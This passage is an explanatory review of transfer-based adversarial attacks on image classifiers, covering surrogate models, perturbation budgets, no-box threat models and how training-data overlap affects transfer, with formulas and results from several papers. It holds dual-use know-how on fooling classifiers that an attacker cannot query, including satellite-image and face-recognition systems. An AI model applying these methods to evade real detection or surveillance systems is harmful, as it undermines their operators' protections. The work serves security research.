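# Attacks on unseen models using only knowledge of their training data

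## Adversarial examples, surrogates and transfer

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, such as a photograph or a news article, that someone has altered slightly to make the model produce a wrong output. People usually don't notice the change to a photograph. The most reliable way to find such an alteration is to inspect the model itself, and the next best is to send it many trial inputs and observe the outputs. An attacker who can do neither can train their own model, called the surrogate, and find alterations that cause errors in it. The attacker then hopes that the same altered inputs also cause errors in the model they can't access, called the target (many papers say "victim"). When an adversarial example made on a surrogate also causes an error in the target, this is called transfer.

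*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013; often cited as 2014) first reported that adversarial examples transfer between deep neural networks. Adversarial examples themselves are older, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them in simple spam filters back to 2004.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a model that gives each input one label from a fixed list, for instance "harbour" or "airfield". The model receives an image as a row of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. It combines these with its own numbers, called weights, to produce a score for every label, then gives the image the label with the highest score.

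Training sets the weights. In supervised learning, developers give a training algorithm many examples with their correct labels, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the scores are. Andrej Karpathy's 2015 post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* describes a single step. The algorithm takes a picture of a banana and computes the gradient, which lists how the banana score would change if each weight increased slightly. It then adjusts all the weights a little to raise the score, perhaps from 30% to 34%. Training repeats this over all the pictures many times.

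An attacker can mislead a trained model with the same kind of gradient calculation used in training. They hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, and change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score of a wrong label.

### Many small changes that add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. Karpathy's post gives an example with ten inputs. The classifier outputs "class 1" if the total is above zero and "class 0" otherwise. The attacker adds 0.5 to each input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.5 from each input with a negative weight.

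| Position | Input | Weight | Product | Altered input | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Second | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Fourth | −2 | −1 | 2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fifth | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sixth | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Seventh | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Eighth | −4 | 1 | −4 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Ninth | 5 | −1 | −5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
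| Tenth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | **−3** | | **2** |

Each alteration adds 0.5 to the score, so ten of them raise it from −3 to 2. The standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability for class 1, which rises from about 5% to 88%. The decision flips even though no input changed by more than 0.5.

Half a unit is a sizeable change to inputs between 1 and 5, but with more inputs, a much smaller change to each can have the same effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. If there are *n* inputs, the weights have average size *m*, and each input may change by at most ε, the score can shift by ε × *m* × *n*, so the shift grows with *n* even when ε stays fixed. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers. With weights of average size 1, an attacker could add the same 5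 points to the score by changing each number by about 0.0004. Random noise of that size would barely affect the score, because about as many of its changes push the score up as push it down.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of altered ones. They allowed a large change, a quarter of the scale from black to white, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people could still read them.

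Deep networks are not linear, though many of their components are. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way, and one step along the gradient did make a deeper digit classifier misread 89.4% of its inputs. This explanation is disputed. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (2016) objects that some linear classifiers are not vulnerable to adversarial examples, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements in which networks were unusually non-linear in exactly the directions that mislead them. The ten-number example is best taken as proof that small changes can add up, not as a full account of what happens inside a deep network.

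### The perturbation budget

The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. It is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, usually measured as the largest change to any one pixel value. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 means that each value may change by at most 8, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change every pixel in the image by the full amount.

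Perturbation budgets vary. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) uses 8/255. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, uses 16/255. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020) uses 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under 13/255.

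An attack's success rate can depend so heavily on the size of the distortion that the rate means very little when reported without it. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples on one digit classifier and tested them on a second, of a different size, trained on the same 30,000 images. At an average distortion of 0.062, the second classifier misread 26.2% of them. When the researchers scaled the same distortions up to 0.1, it misread 98%, while random noise of that strength caused an error rate of only 2.8%.

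Attacks on text classifiers need a different kind of limit from attacks on images, because words have no numerical scale like that of pixel values, on which a change can be capped at 8/255. The altered sentence must also still mean the same thing to a reader.

### Three kinds of access

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target, including its weights, and can compute the gradient on the target itself. Few outsiders ever have this access, and according to NIST the main reason to study such attacks is to learn how a system performs against the worst possible adversary.

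Other attackers can only query the model, which returns scores or sometimes just the predicted label. By comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs, they can estimate the gradient without seeing the model's weights. Recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

Some attackers have neither the target model's weights nor its outputs. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, separates attackers by whether they can query the target before sending the final altered input. It gives the example of someone who writes malware to evade a victim's scanner but can't test it on that scanner first. The malware eventually reaches the scanner, but its writer gets no feedback that would help improve it.

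The common term "black-box" obscures this distinction. Some writers use it for attacks that query the target, while Mamede and colleagues use it for attackers who see none of the target's predictions while preparing their images. The narrower term "no-box" means an attack in which the attacker can neither access the target's weights nor query it, although papers differ on what data the attacker may have.

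An attack that uses a surrogate is not necessarily no-box. In some well-known experiments, the attacker queries the target and trains the surrogate on the outputs. This makes the surrogate partly a copy of the target, so the results do not carry over to a target the attacker cannot query.

### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the target misclassifies after the attack. Mamede and colleagues define it this way so that it does not count mistakes the target would have made anyway. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, calls the same fraction the "fooling rate". Other papers report the drop in the target's accuracy over all inputs.

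Suppose a target labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. After an attacker alters all 1,000, the target mislabels 240 of those 800. The attack success rate is 240 out of 800, or 30%, and accuracy falls from 80% to 56%, a drop of 24 percentage points. If a worse target labeled only 500 images correctly before the attack and mislabeled 240 of those afterward, accuracy would again drop by 24 points, but the success rate would be 48%. Operators can use the drop to see how much the whole system has deteriorated, while attackers can use the success rate to see how likely an alteration is to spoil a correct answer.

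Some papers use neither number. Wang and colleagues give a formula that counts every adversarial example the target gets wrong, whether or not it got the original right. For the target with 800 correct answers, that gives 440 out of 1,000, or 44%, but 20 of those percentage points come from images it already got wrong before the attack. The difference hardly matters if the test images are so easy that every model gets them right, but it makes an attack on a weak target look more effective than it is.

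Miller and Vosoughi report the accuracy left after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. They also report the loss as a proportion of the original accuracy. A target left with 2.23% accuracy, for example, had lost 97.65% of its original accuracy. In the invented example, this proportion is 24 out of 80, or 30%, which equals the success rate. The two measures are equal as long as the attack doesn't accidentally correct any image the model had misclassified. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) instead reports "accuracy degradation", with a best result of 17.19% against defended models. A higher success rate in another paper does not show that this attack was weaker.

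The attacker's goal also matters. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the target gives the wrong label the attacker chose. With two labels, such as "real" and "fake", the two attacks are the same because there is only one wrong label. The targeted attack is much harder when there are a thousand labels.

### Backbones, pretraining and shared weights

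A backbone, such as ResNet-34, is the main network design that turns an input into features, a compact set of numbers that describe it. A smaller part, the head, turns the features into labels. *Battle of the Backbones* (2023) compares how well popular backbones perform on different tasks, including labelling satellite images.

Pretraining is training a model on a large general dataset before training it for its task. For a long time, developers pretrained image models on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on their own examples.

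Two models have shared weights if both start from the same pretrained parameter file. An attacker who knows which public file a target started from can attack the target without knowing the rest of it. The attack in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses only that file and changes an image until its features are far from the original's.

Some papers use "backbone" for both a model's architecture and its downloaded weights, but the difference matters here. Two teams that each train a ResNet-34 from scratch share an architecture but no weights. If both start from the same pretrained file, they also share starting weights, even if one then trains on harbours and the other on farmland. Transfer between their models would then be little evidence about the effect of the harbour or farmland data, because the shared starting weights could explain it.

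### Targets that never answer

Outsiders cannot buy access to an intelligence service's classifier for satellite images or news text, send it test inputs, or see its output. They therefore cannot use attacks that need its weights or queries to it, and they cannot learn whether an altered input worked. But the people the service watches control some of the classifier's inputs, such as the appearance of their airfields and the text of their newspapers.

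Outsiders can also often guess what public data the model learned from, because anyone who builds such a classifier has good reason to start from public collections of labelled images or articles and add private material. Suya and colleagues treat partial overlap between the attacker's data and the target's as a separate case, and Mamede and colleagues likewise consider an attacker who can reproduce only the public part of the training data.

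Miller and Vosoughi conclude that keeping a model's weights and outputs secret is not an effective defence if the adversary can train a model on "a compatible dataset". Their evidence is strong for the case they tested, but in their main experiments the surrogate and target both learned from CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The attacker therefore had the same dataset as the target, rather than merely a compatible one. An attacker who has to guess at a service's training data would probably have less than half of it.

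## What an attacker may know in a no-box attack

Papers differ widely on how much data a no-box attacker may have. One paper may report a successful no-box attack by an attacker with 10,000 training images, and another by an attacker with 20.

*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) allows the attacker the most knowledge. The attacker has a reference dataset similar to the target's training data, such as a separate sample from the same source. The attacker also knows a family of models that includes the target and can train a model from that family, which might be a single architecture or something much broader. The definition does not require the attacker to have the exact training set, though in some of the paper's experiments the attacker has it and lacks only the target's architecture.

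Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, allow the attacker at most tens of images from the target model's problem domain. Someone attacking a face recogniser, for instance, might collect ten photographs of faces. The attacker has neither a large training set nor a model that someone else trained on one.

In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) allow the attacker only some samples that the target very probably classifies correctly, and they expect the number to be small. They point out that an attacker with as many images as the target's developers could train a similar model, so the secrecy of the training set would hardly matter. By that standard, the attacker in Bose and colleagues' main experiment is not a no-box attacker, because that attacker has exactly as many images as the target's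 developers.

### Four levels of knowledge

These attackers differ mainly in how closely their data match the target's, and in how much they have.

| Level | What the attacker has | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact training set | The examples the target learned from | Miller and Vosoughi; Bose and colleagues, in some tests |
| Same-source data | Different examples from the same source, enough to train a normal surrogate | Bose and colleagues, in their main test |
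| A few examples | Usually between two and a thousand inputs of the same kind | Li and colleagues; Sun and colleagues |
| No data | Only the input to alter | One attack in the survey by Suya and colleagues |

Suya and colleagues sort their 164 attacks by similar criteria. They rate the quality of the attacker's data by whether its distribution has no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with that of the target's data, and the quantity by whether it is enough to train a surrogate that performs decently. "Complete overlap" covers both the exact training set and new samples from the same distribution, so their taxonomy does not separate the top two levels of the table. If the attacker downloads a pretrained model, Suya and colleagues classify the attack by the model's training data, because the attacker benefits from those data without holding them.

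The survey found very few attacks at the weakest levels. For attackers with no queries and no pretrained model, it lists one attack that uses no data, by Zhang and colleagues (2022), which manipulates the frequencies in an image and requires no training. It lists two that use a few images, the attacks by Li and Sun. It found none that use plenty of data overlapping only partly, or not at all, with the target's.

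Suya and colleagues call this last case perhaps the most relevant in practice. Few people can sample from a private training distribution, but almost anyone can collect many roughly similar images from the internet. An outsider who guesses at an intelligence service's training data is in this position too. Four attacks in the survey do involve partial overlap, through a pretrained model. Suya and colleagues cite one of them, by Richards and colleagues (2021), as evidence that attacks can be much less successful without a high overlap. Their count ends in 2023, so it omits later work on partial data, such as that of Mamede and colleagues.

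### A game against every model in the family

An attacker who knows only the target's family can't tell which member of it they will face. Bose and colleagues therefore prepare for the member that is hardest to fool. They set up a game between a generator, a network *g* that alters images, and a classifier *f* from the family:

max over *g*, min over *f*, of E[ ℓ( *f*( *g*(*x*, *y*, *z*) ), *y* ) ]

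Here *x* is an image and *y* is its correct label. The random value *z* lets the generator alter the same image in different ways. The altered image *g*(*x*, *y*, *z*) must stay within the perturbation budget. The classifier labels the altered image, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over all images and random values.

The inner part, "min over *f*", picks the classifier in the family with the lowest average loss on the altered images. The outer part, "max over *g*", picks the generator that makes that lowest loss as high as possible. Every other classifier in the family, including the target, must then have an average loss at least as high.

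On its own, this formula prepares the attacker for classifiers that nobody would use, because a member of the family might cope well with altered images and badly with ordinary ones. The reference dataset helps to exclude these. Bose and colleagues add a second term to the quantity inside the game:

\+ λ E_ref[ ℓ( *f*(*x*), *y* ) ]

The game includes a term equal to the classifier's loss on unaltered reference images, multiplied by a weight λ. Because of this term, the classifier must also do well on ordinary data, as the target presumably does. Bose and colleagues report that the most effective attacks needed a λ above zero. So in their method, data from the same source as the target's training data narrow down which models the target could be.

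For linear classifiers with two labels, +1 and −1, the game has an exact solution:

*g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* − *y* × ε × sign(*w*)

For an input with the label −1, this is the rule from the ten-number example, except that the weights *w* come from the best classifier in the game instead of the target. The same alteration works across the family because linear classifiers depend mostly on the average input of each class, and the generator moves the two averages closer together.

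Bose and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, where neither side can improve alone, for families of classifiers that meet certain mathematical conditions. Linear classifiers on fixed features meet these conditions, but neural networks with a fixed architecture do not. For deep networks, the theory is therefore a reason to try the method, not a guarantee.

The researchers tested the generator on CIFAR-10 at a budget of almost exactly 8/255. They divided the data into separate sets of 10,000 images, trained a ResNet-18 on each, and used one network as the surrogate for the others. The generator's success rate was 87.0%. An existing attack, which randomly transforms the image while it computes the alteration, reached 84.0%, and three others ranged from 9.1% to 60.5%. The game therefore added little to the best earlier method. More importantly, surrogates trained on different images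 from the same source can be very effective at a common budget. But the surrogate and target also had the same architecture, so we can't tell from this test how much of the success came from similar data.

In another experiment, the ResNet-18 surrogate and target were trained on the same data, and the target misclassified 97.1% of the altered images. That figure includes images the target misclassified before the attack, about 13% of the total, and these networks apparently had more training images than the ones trained on 10,000. The extra ten points therefore should not be attributed to the shared data.

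The attack was much less effective against a CIFAR-10 model defended by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. It raised that model's error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

### Learning from twenty images

Li and colleagues gave their attacker at most 20 images from two classes, including the image to alter. Ordinary training fails with so few images because a deep network overfits. It has far more weights than examples, so it can fit all 20 by relying on accidental details, such as a background that appears in only one class. The usual remedies, such as training on slightly modified copies of the images, helped only a little. The resulting classifiers correctly labelled 64% to 68% of new images from the same two classes, compared with 50% for guessing.

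Li and colleagues changed what the network has to learn. They used an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into features and a decoder that turns the features back into an image. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. Theirs learns to produce a prototype, one image picked at random from each class. If the classes are cats and dogs, the network must output the same cat picture for every cat and the same dog picture for every dog. Training minimises the average squared difference between the output and the correct prototype:

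L = (1/*n*) × Σ ‖ Dec(Enc(*x*ᵢ)) − prototype for the class of *x*ᵢ ‖²

Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder, and *n* is the number of images. The network can't do this well unless it distinguishes the two classes. The target is now a whole picture instead of one of two labels, so each example gives the training algorithm much more to fit, which probably explains why the network overfits less. It distinguished the classes in 73% of new images. To attack, Li and colleagues alter an image so that the output moves away from the image's own prototype and towards the other one. They then apply an existing technique that strengthens the effect on the encoder's features.

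They measured the accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers on the altered images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Surrogate | Training images | Average accuracy of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 87.55% |
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.29% |
| Autoencoder that reproduces its input | 20 | 57.78% |
| Autoencoder that reassembles a shuffled image | 20 | 46.04% |
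| Autoencoder that undoes a rotation | 20 | 45.35% |
| Autoencoder with prototypes | 20 | 33.94% |
| The same with 20 decoders, each with its own prototypes | 20 | 31.26% |
| ResNet-50 classifier | 1.2 million | 36.26% |

Alterations made with the ordinary classifier lowered the targets' accuracy by only about six points, although they had the same budget as the others, so a large budget is not enough. The alteration must also have the right structure, and an autoencoder can learn something about that structure from 20 images. The best autoencoder outperformed a ResNet-50 surrogate trained on the targets' own training set. That comparison favors the autoencoder, though, because the ResNet-50 was used with a simpler attack that lacked the strengthening step.

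Li and colleagues also attacked a commercial celebrity recogniser run by Clarifai. They trained each surrogate on 10 face images of two people. At a budget of 0.1, the recogniser's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40%. A surrogate trained on millions of faces did only slightly better, reducing accuracy to 14.29%.

### Attacking only the first layer

Sun and colleagues returned to ordinary classifiers but used only part of them. The early layers of an image network respond to simple features such as edges and textures, and later layers combine these into evidence for particular classes. Earlier research had found that, if developers vary the training images heavily, early layers trained on a few images resemble those trained on millions. An attacker with little data might therefore copy the target's early layers well, even if the copy's later layers are useless.

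Sun and colleagues trained their surrogate, a simplified ResNet-18, on 1,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set, an average of one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It labelled only 2.36% of new images correctly, compared with 63.24% for a surrogate trained on the full training set. They ignored its labels and instead altered an image until the surrogate's first layer produced features similar to those of a second image from a different class.

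The surrogate's first layer still differs somewhat from the target's. Sun and colleagues deal with this by treating a difference in weights as a difference in the image. If the surrogate's first-layer weights are *w* and the target's are *w* + *wA*, where *A* is an unknown matrix, then

(*w* + *wA*)*x* = *w*(*x* + *Ax*)

The target's first layer responds to the image *x* exactly as the surrogate's would respond to the slightly different image *x* + *Ax*. The attacker doesn't know *A*, so they look for an alteration that still works after the small change to the images that weakens it most. This resembles the game in Bose and colleagues' paper, where the attacker also prepares for the worst target within some range.

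Sun and colleagues tested seven ImageNet classifiers, which averaged 66.99% accuracy on unaltered images. At a budget of 0.1, an attack on the whole of a surrogate trained on 1,000 images reduced their average accuracy to 50.31%. An attack on the surrogate's first layer reduced it to 26.69%, or to 17.37% when the attack allowed for the unknown difference in weights. The same basic attack on a surrogate trained on the full training data reduced it to 14.25%.

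This is the source of the paper's claim that one sample per class comes within about 3% of the full training data. The claim holds for that pair of attacks, but with a better attack the full-data surrogate reduced accuracy to 9.74%, which widens the gap to nearly eight points. Labels made little difference, as a surrogate trained on 1,000 unlabelled images reduced the targets' accuracy to 18.08%.

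The paper also reports a stronger result than Li's, but it repeats Li's published figures, which came from different test images. The target models in Li's experiment started at 87.55% accuracy, so we can't tell from the two sets of numbers which method is better.

### Less data requires a larger budget

The results look different at smaller budgets. The next table restates them as the share of original accuracy that the target lost, which makes tests with different starting accuracies easier to compare. The large-data surrogates were trained on the targets' own training set in the ImageNet tests and on a separate collection of faces in the Clarifai test.

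| Test | Budget | Loss with small-data surrogate | Loss with large-data surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.1 | 64% | 59% |
| | 0.08 | 51% | 55% |
| Li and colleagues, Clarifai | 0.1 | 85% | 86% |
| | 0.08 | 66% | 78% |
| Sun and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.1 | 74% | 79% |
| | 0.05 | 36% | 65% |

In all three tests, shrinking the budget weakened attacks from the small-data surrogate more than attacks from the surrogate with the full training data. At a budget of 0.05, the accuracy gap between them, about three points in Sun's experiment, had grown to 19 points, and attacks from the full-data surrogate lowered accuracy by nearly twice as much.

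Budgets of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.1 are about 1.6, 2.5 and 3.2 times the common 8/255, so even the smallest is generous. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their altered images may show visible artefacts at 0.1, somewhat like moiré patterns. Even well-equipped attackers can struggle at 8/255. When Suya and colleagues used four surrogates trained on ImageNet to attack other ImageNet classifiers, halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 reduced the success rate of some attacks to below 60%. A surrogate trained on 20 images would probably do considerably worse.

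If 20 images can be enough for transfer, the attacker doesn't need the exact training set. But having it can still be a large advantage, especially when the changes to an image must be small. This may be because large changes can disrupt edges and textures that every photograph classifier uses, while small changes have to exploit finer patterns that depend more on the training data. The surrogate with 2.36% accuracy fits this explanation, since it had learned almost nothing useful about the classes.

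Sun and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, which labelled 55.62% of unaltered images correctly. The full-data surrogate reduced this only to 48.11%, but the 1,000-image surrogate reduced it to 29.13%. They don't explain the result, but adversarial training may have made the model less dependent on finer patterns while leaving it vulnerable to cruder damage.

It is also unclear whether the attacker can do without data from the target's source. In both sets of ImageNet experiments, the attacker's few images came from ImageNet's validation set, which has the same source as the targets' training data, so Suya and colleagues place both attacks under complete overlap. Sun and colleagues also tried a surrogate trained on another public collection, STL-10, and it worked slightly better than their main one. But STL-10's images came from ImageNet, so this was hardly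 a test of unrelated data. The Clarifai experiment is better evidence, because the attacker's face photographs came from a public research collection and Clarifai had chosen its training data independently.

These results date from 2020 to 2022. The targets with known designs were convolutional networks, then the standard type for image classification, and Li and colleagues tested Clarifai's service as it was in 2020. Their 15.40% result is evidence that an attack using ten photographs worked on a commercial system at that time, but it is not an estimate of how well the attack would work on a current one.

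## Identical examples, shared classes and shared sources

Two models with "the same training data" may share identical examples, the same labels, or a common source of examples. In the usual experiment, both models learn from one public dataset and share all three, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

Suppose a public archive holds several hundred thousand images from one satellite. One team downloads 10,000 of them and labels each as a port, an airfield, farmland or forest. Another team downloads a different 10,000 and labels each as a port, an airfield, a railway yard or a mine. The teams have no images in common, so the sample overlap is zero. They share two of their four labels, so the class overlap is 50%. But the two sets are same-source data, because the same camera took all 20,000 images from roughly the same height and the archive's operator processed them in the same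 way.

If the second team had used another satellite's archive, the class overlap would still be 50%, but the source would be different. If both teams had downloaded the same images and sorted them by different lists of labels, they would have complete sample overlap but little class overlap. Sample and class overlap are both percentages, but there is no agreed scale for how similar two sources are, so experimenters usually treat them as either the same or different.

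An outsider who guessed the right archive would probably still not know which images an intelligence service picked or exactly how its analysts sorted them into classes.

### Varying the overlap

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied sample overlap and class overlap separately. Their attacker can't query the target, doesn't know its training data or labels, and has only one attempt. One of their examples is a hospital that uses a model to judge pain from patients' faces. Someone who fakes pain to obtain drugs could collect photographs of faces, but wouldn't know which of the many medical ways of classifying pain the hospital used.

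The researchers used four public datasets. Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, while CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) have a hundred. Every model learned half of a dataset's classes from half of its images, which kept the training sets the same size whatever the overlap. The surrogate and target were always ResNets with the same architecture. The researchers trained both from scratch, so they shared no weights.

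They tested sample overlaps of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and combined each with several levels of class overlap, from two shared classes to all of them. This gave 25 settings for CIFAR-100. They ran each setting five times with newly drawn classes and images, which meant training 250 models for that dataset alone.

The sample overlap applies only to the shared classes. If two CIFAR-100 models share 2 of their 50 classes, a sample overlap of 100% means that both were trained on the same pictures of those two classes, which make up about 4% of each training set. Richards and colleagues measured success by how much the attack lowered the target's accuracy on new images from the shared classes, so their figures are not attack success rates.

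The table gives the correlation between success and each kind of overlap. A correlation of 1 means success rises with overlap exactly along a straight line, −1 means it falls exactly along one, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation.

| Dataset | Classes per model | Correlation with sample overlap | Correlation with class overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
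| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 50 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On the two datasets with a hundred classes, attacks worked better the more images the models had in common. On CIFAR-10, however, attacks worked better with no shared images than with complete overlap. Class overlap clearly helped on the two ten-class datasets, but its relation with success was weak or negative on the others.

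The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in success that a straight line accounts for. For sample overlap, this share is about two thirds on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet but only a tenth on Fashion-MNIST. For class overlap, it is two thirds on Fashion-MNIST and less than a tenth on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet. A high share means that success follows the line closely, but the rise in success with overlap may still be small.

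Richards and colleagues have no explanation for the differences between datasets. The number of images per class may explain them, though this is a guess based on only four datasets. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images per class, while CIFAR-100 has only 600. A model probably learns much the same thing from two separate samples of thousands of cat pictures, but with only a few hundred, it may matter more which ones it was trained on.

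None of the settings tests an attacker whose data come from a different source. Even at zero sample overlap, the surrogate and target were trained on separate parts of one dataset, whose creators collected, labelled and resized all the images in the same way. The two satellite teams are in the same position. The experiment is therefore good evidence only of what an attacker loses by not having the identical examples.

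The perturbation budget was also very large, at 0.3. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is more than nine times the common 8/255, and people would easily notice changes of this size. Even so, accuracy on Mini-ImageNet fell by only 35 percentage points when the models shared half their classes and three quarters of the images in them, and the attacks did better there than in any adjacent setting in the grid.

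This may be partly because Richards and colleagues used a standard attack that isn't designed to transfer. They also tried one designed for transfer, but it brought only small gains, and only in some settings. When the attacker can make only small changes, sample overlap might matter more than these correlations suggest, since surrogates trained on a few images fell furthest behind under that limit.

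### Not knowing the target's classes

Richards and colleagues also found that results varied more from one run to the next when the models shared fewer classes, on both CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet. A more detailed test on a sample of ImageNet showed the greatest variation when the models shared 25 classes or fewer. The average result is then a poor predictor of what an attacker would achieve in a single attempt, so a cautious attacker would have to plan for a result well below the average.

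Some of the variation probably comes from how an attack picks a wrong label. If the surrogate distinguishes two breeds of dog, the easiest way to make it err is to alter a picture of one breed so that the surrogate labels it as the other. That alteration may be useless against a target that has no label for the second breed. Richards and colleagues therefore modified the attack to compute the alteration with randomly chosen classes hidden in the surrogate's output, and to average the results over many random choices. This prevents the alteration from depending on any one class.

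Masking the classes in this way removed almost all of the relation between success and class overlap on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, but success still increased with sample overlap. This is the paper's best evidence that the two kinds of overlap work differently. Masking lets an attacker largely compensate for not knowing the target's labels, but it doesn't replace the missing images. The researchers saw the same general trend on the full ImageNet collection, although they could do only one run per setting there and tested at most 100 shared classes.

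Richards and colleagues also repeated the Mini-ImageNet experiment with adversarial training. Targets trained with this defence were less accurate under attack than ordinary ones, by up to 5.9 percentage points. The harm was smallest when the models shared all their classes and images, which is how researchers normally test the defence. They suggest that adversarial training prepares a model only for alterations based on its own classes. However, they also adversarially trained the surrogate, so stronger attacks from it could also explain some of the result.

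### Collecting the images again

An attacker who has only the target's labels could search the web for matching pictures. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues tried this against classifiers trained on ImageNet in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025).

Jalwana and colleagues first audited 18 earlier attacks to check whether the surrogate and target in each evaluation shared training data and labels. Nearly all shared both. The audit lists two attacks as having no shared training data. One queries the target, and the other comes from Szegedy and colleagues' paper, which also includes tests with shared images. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that the field has overestimated how well attacks transfer to a target the attacker knows nothing about.

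For their own test, they downloaded about 2 million images from services such as Flickr and Google, using ImageNet's 1,000 labels as search terms. They trained surrogates on groups of up to 25 classes, with about 1,000 images per class. The classes included tanks, warplanes, submarines, aircraft carriers, koalas and ostriches. They checked the images for these classes by hand and discarded about a quarter as irrelevant. The target models did not have ten of the 25 labels.

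Jalwana and colleagues trained a separate network to generate alterations that fooled every surrogate in an ensemble. They applied the alterations to ImageNet pictures and measured how much the accuracy of three ImageNet classifiers fell. For comparison, they ran the same attack with surrogates trained on ImageNet, so the surrogates and targets shared both their training data and their 1,000 labels.

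The next table gives the average drop in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points. The last column divides the drop for 24 downloaded classes by the drop for ImageNet surrogates. (The paper gives the size of the largest group as 25 in some places and 24 in others.)

| Surrogates | 2 classes, downloaded | 14 classes, downloaded | 24 classes, downloaded | 1,000 classes, ImageNet | Share retained |
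|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 | 93% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 | 85% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 | 81% |

Surrogates trained on newly collected pictures kept 81% to 93% of the effect. That is a high share for an attacker with none of the target's data, but the comparison changes several things at once.

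The most obvious difference is the number of classes. With three surrogates, going from 2 to 24 downloaded classes increased the drop by 20 points, while switching from those 24 classes to ImageNet's own data and labels added only 4. The ImageNet surrogates also had about 1.2 million training images, compared with roughly 24,000. Both differences favour the ImageNet surrogates, so the loss from using different pictures may be even smaller than the table suggests.

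Other problems would make the retained share look too high. Jalwana and colleagues do not appear to state whether the surrogates trained on downloaded pictures started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, as was common practice. If so, the surrogates had already learned from the targets' training images. The researchers also do not report checking the downloaded pictures for copies of ImageNet's. ImageNet's creators also searched the web for the same words, so some pictures could be identical, and even the new ones came from a very similar source.

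The paper does not appear to state a perturbation budget for these tests either, so the drops are hard to compare with those in other papers. The results are also erratic. When the researchers reversed the roles and used ImageNet surrogates to attack models trained on 24 downloaded classes, the three-surrogate ensemble reduced accuracy by 27 points, and adding a ResNet-34 increased the drop to 58 points. If one extra surrogate can double the effect, the difference between 81% and 93% probably means little.

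The surrogates and targets also came from similar architecture families. The targets were a ResNet-50, a VGG-13 and a MobileNet-V2, and most of the ensembles contained close relatives of at least two of them. Similar architectures may therefore explain some of the transfer that remained when the data changed.

### Different sources and different architectures

An experiment has to vary both data source and architecture to separate their effects. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) proposed a framework that does this. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and class balance, which is the share of training examples in each class. The surrogate and target either match or differ on each of the three, which gives eight combinations.

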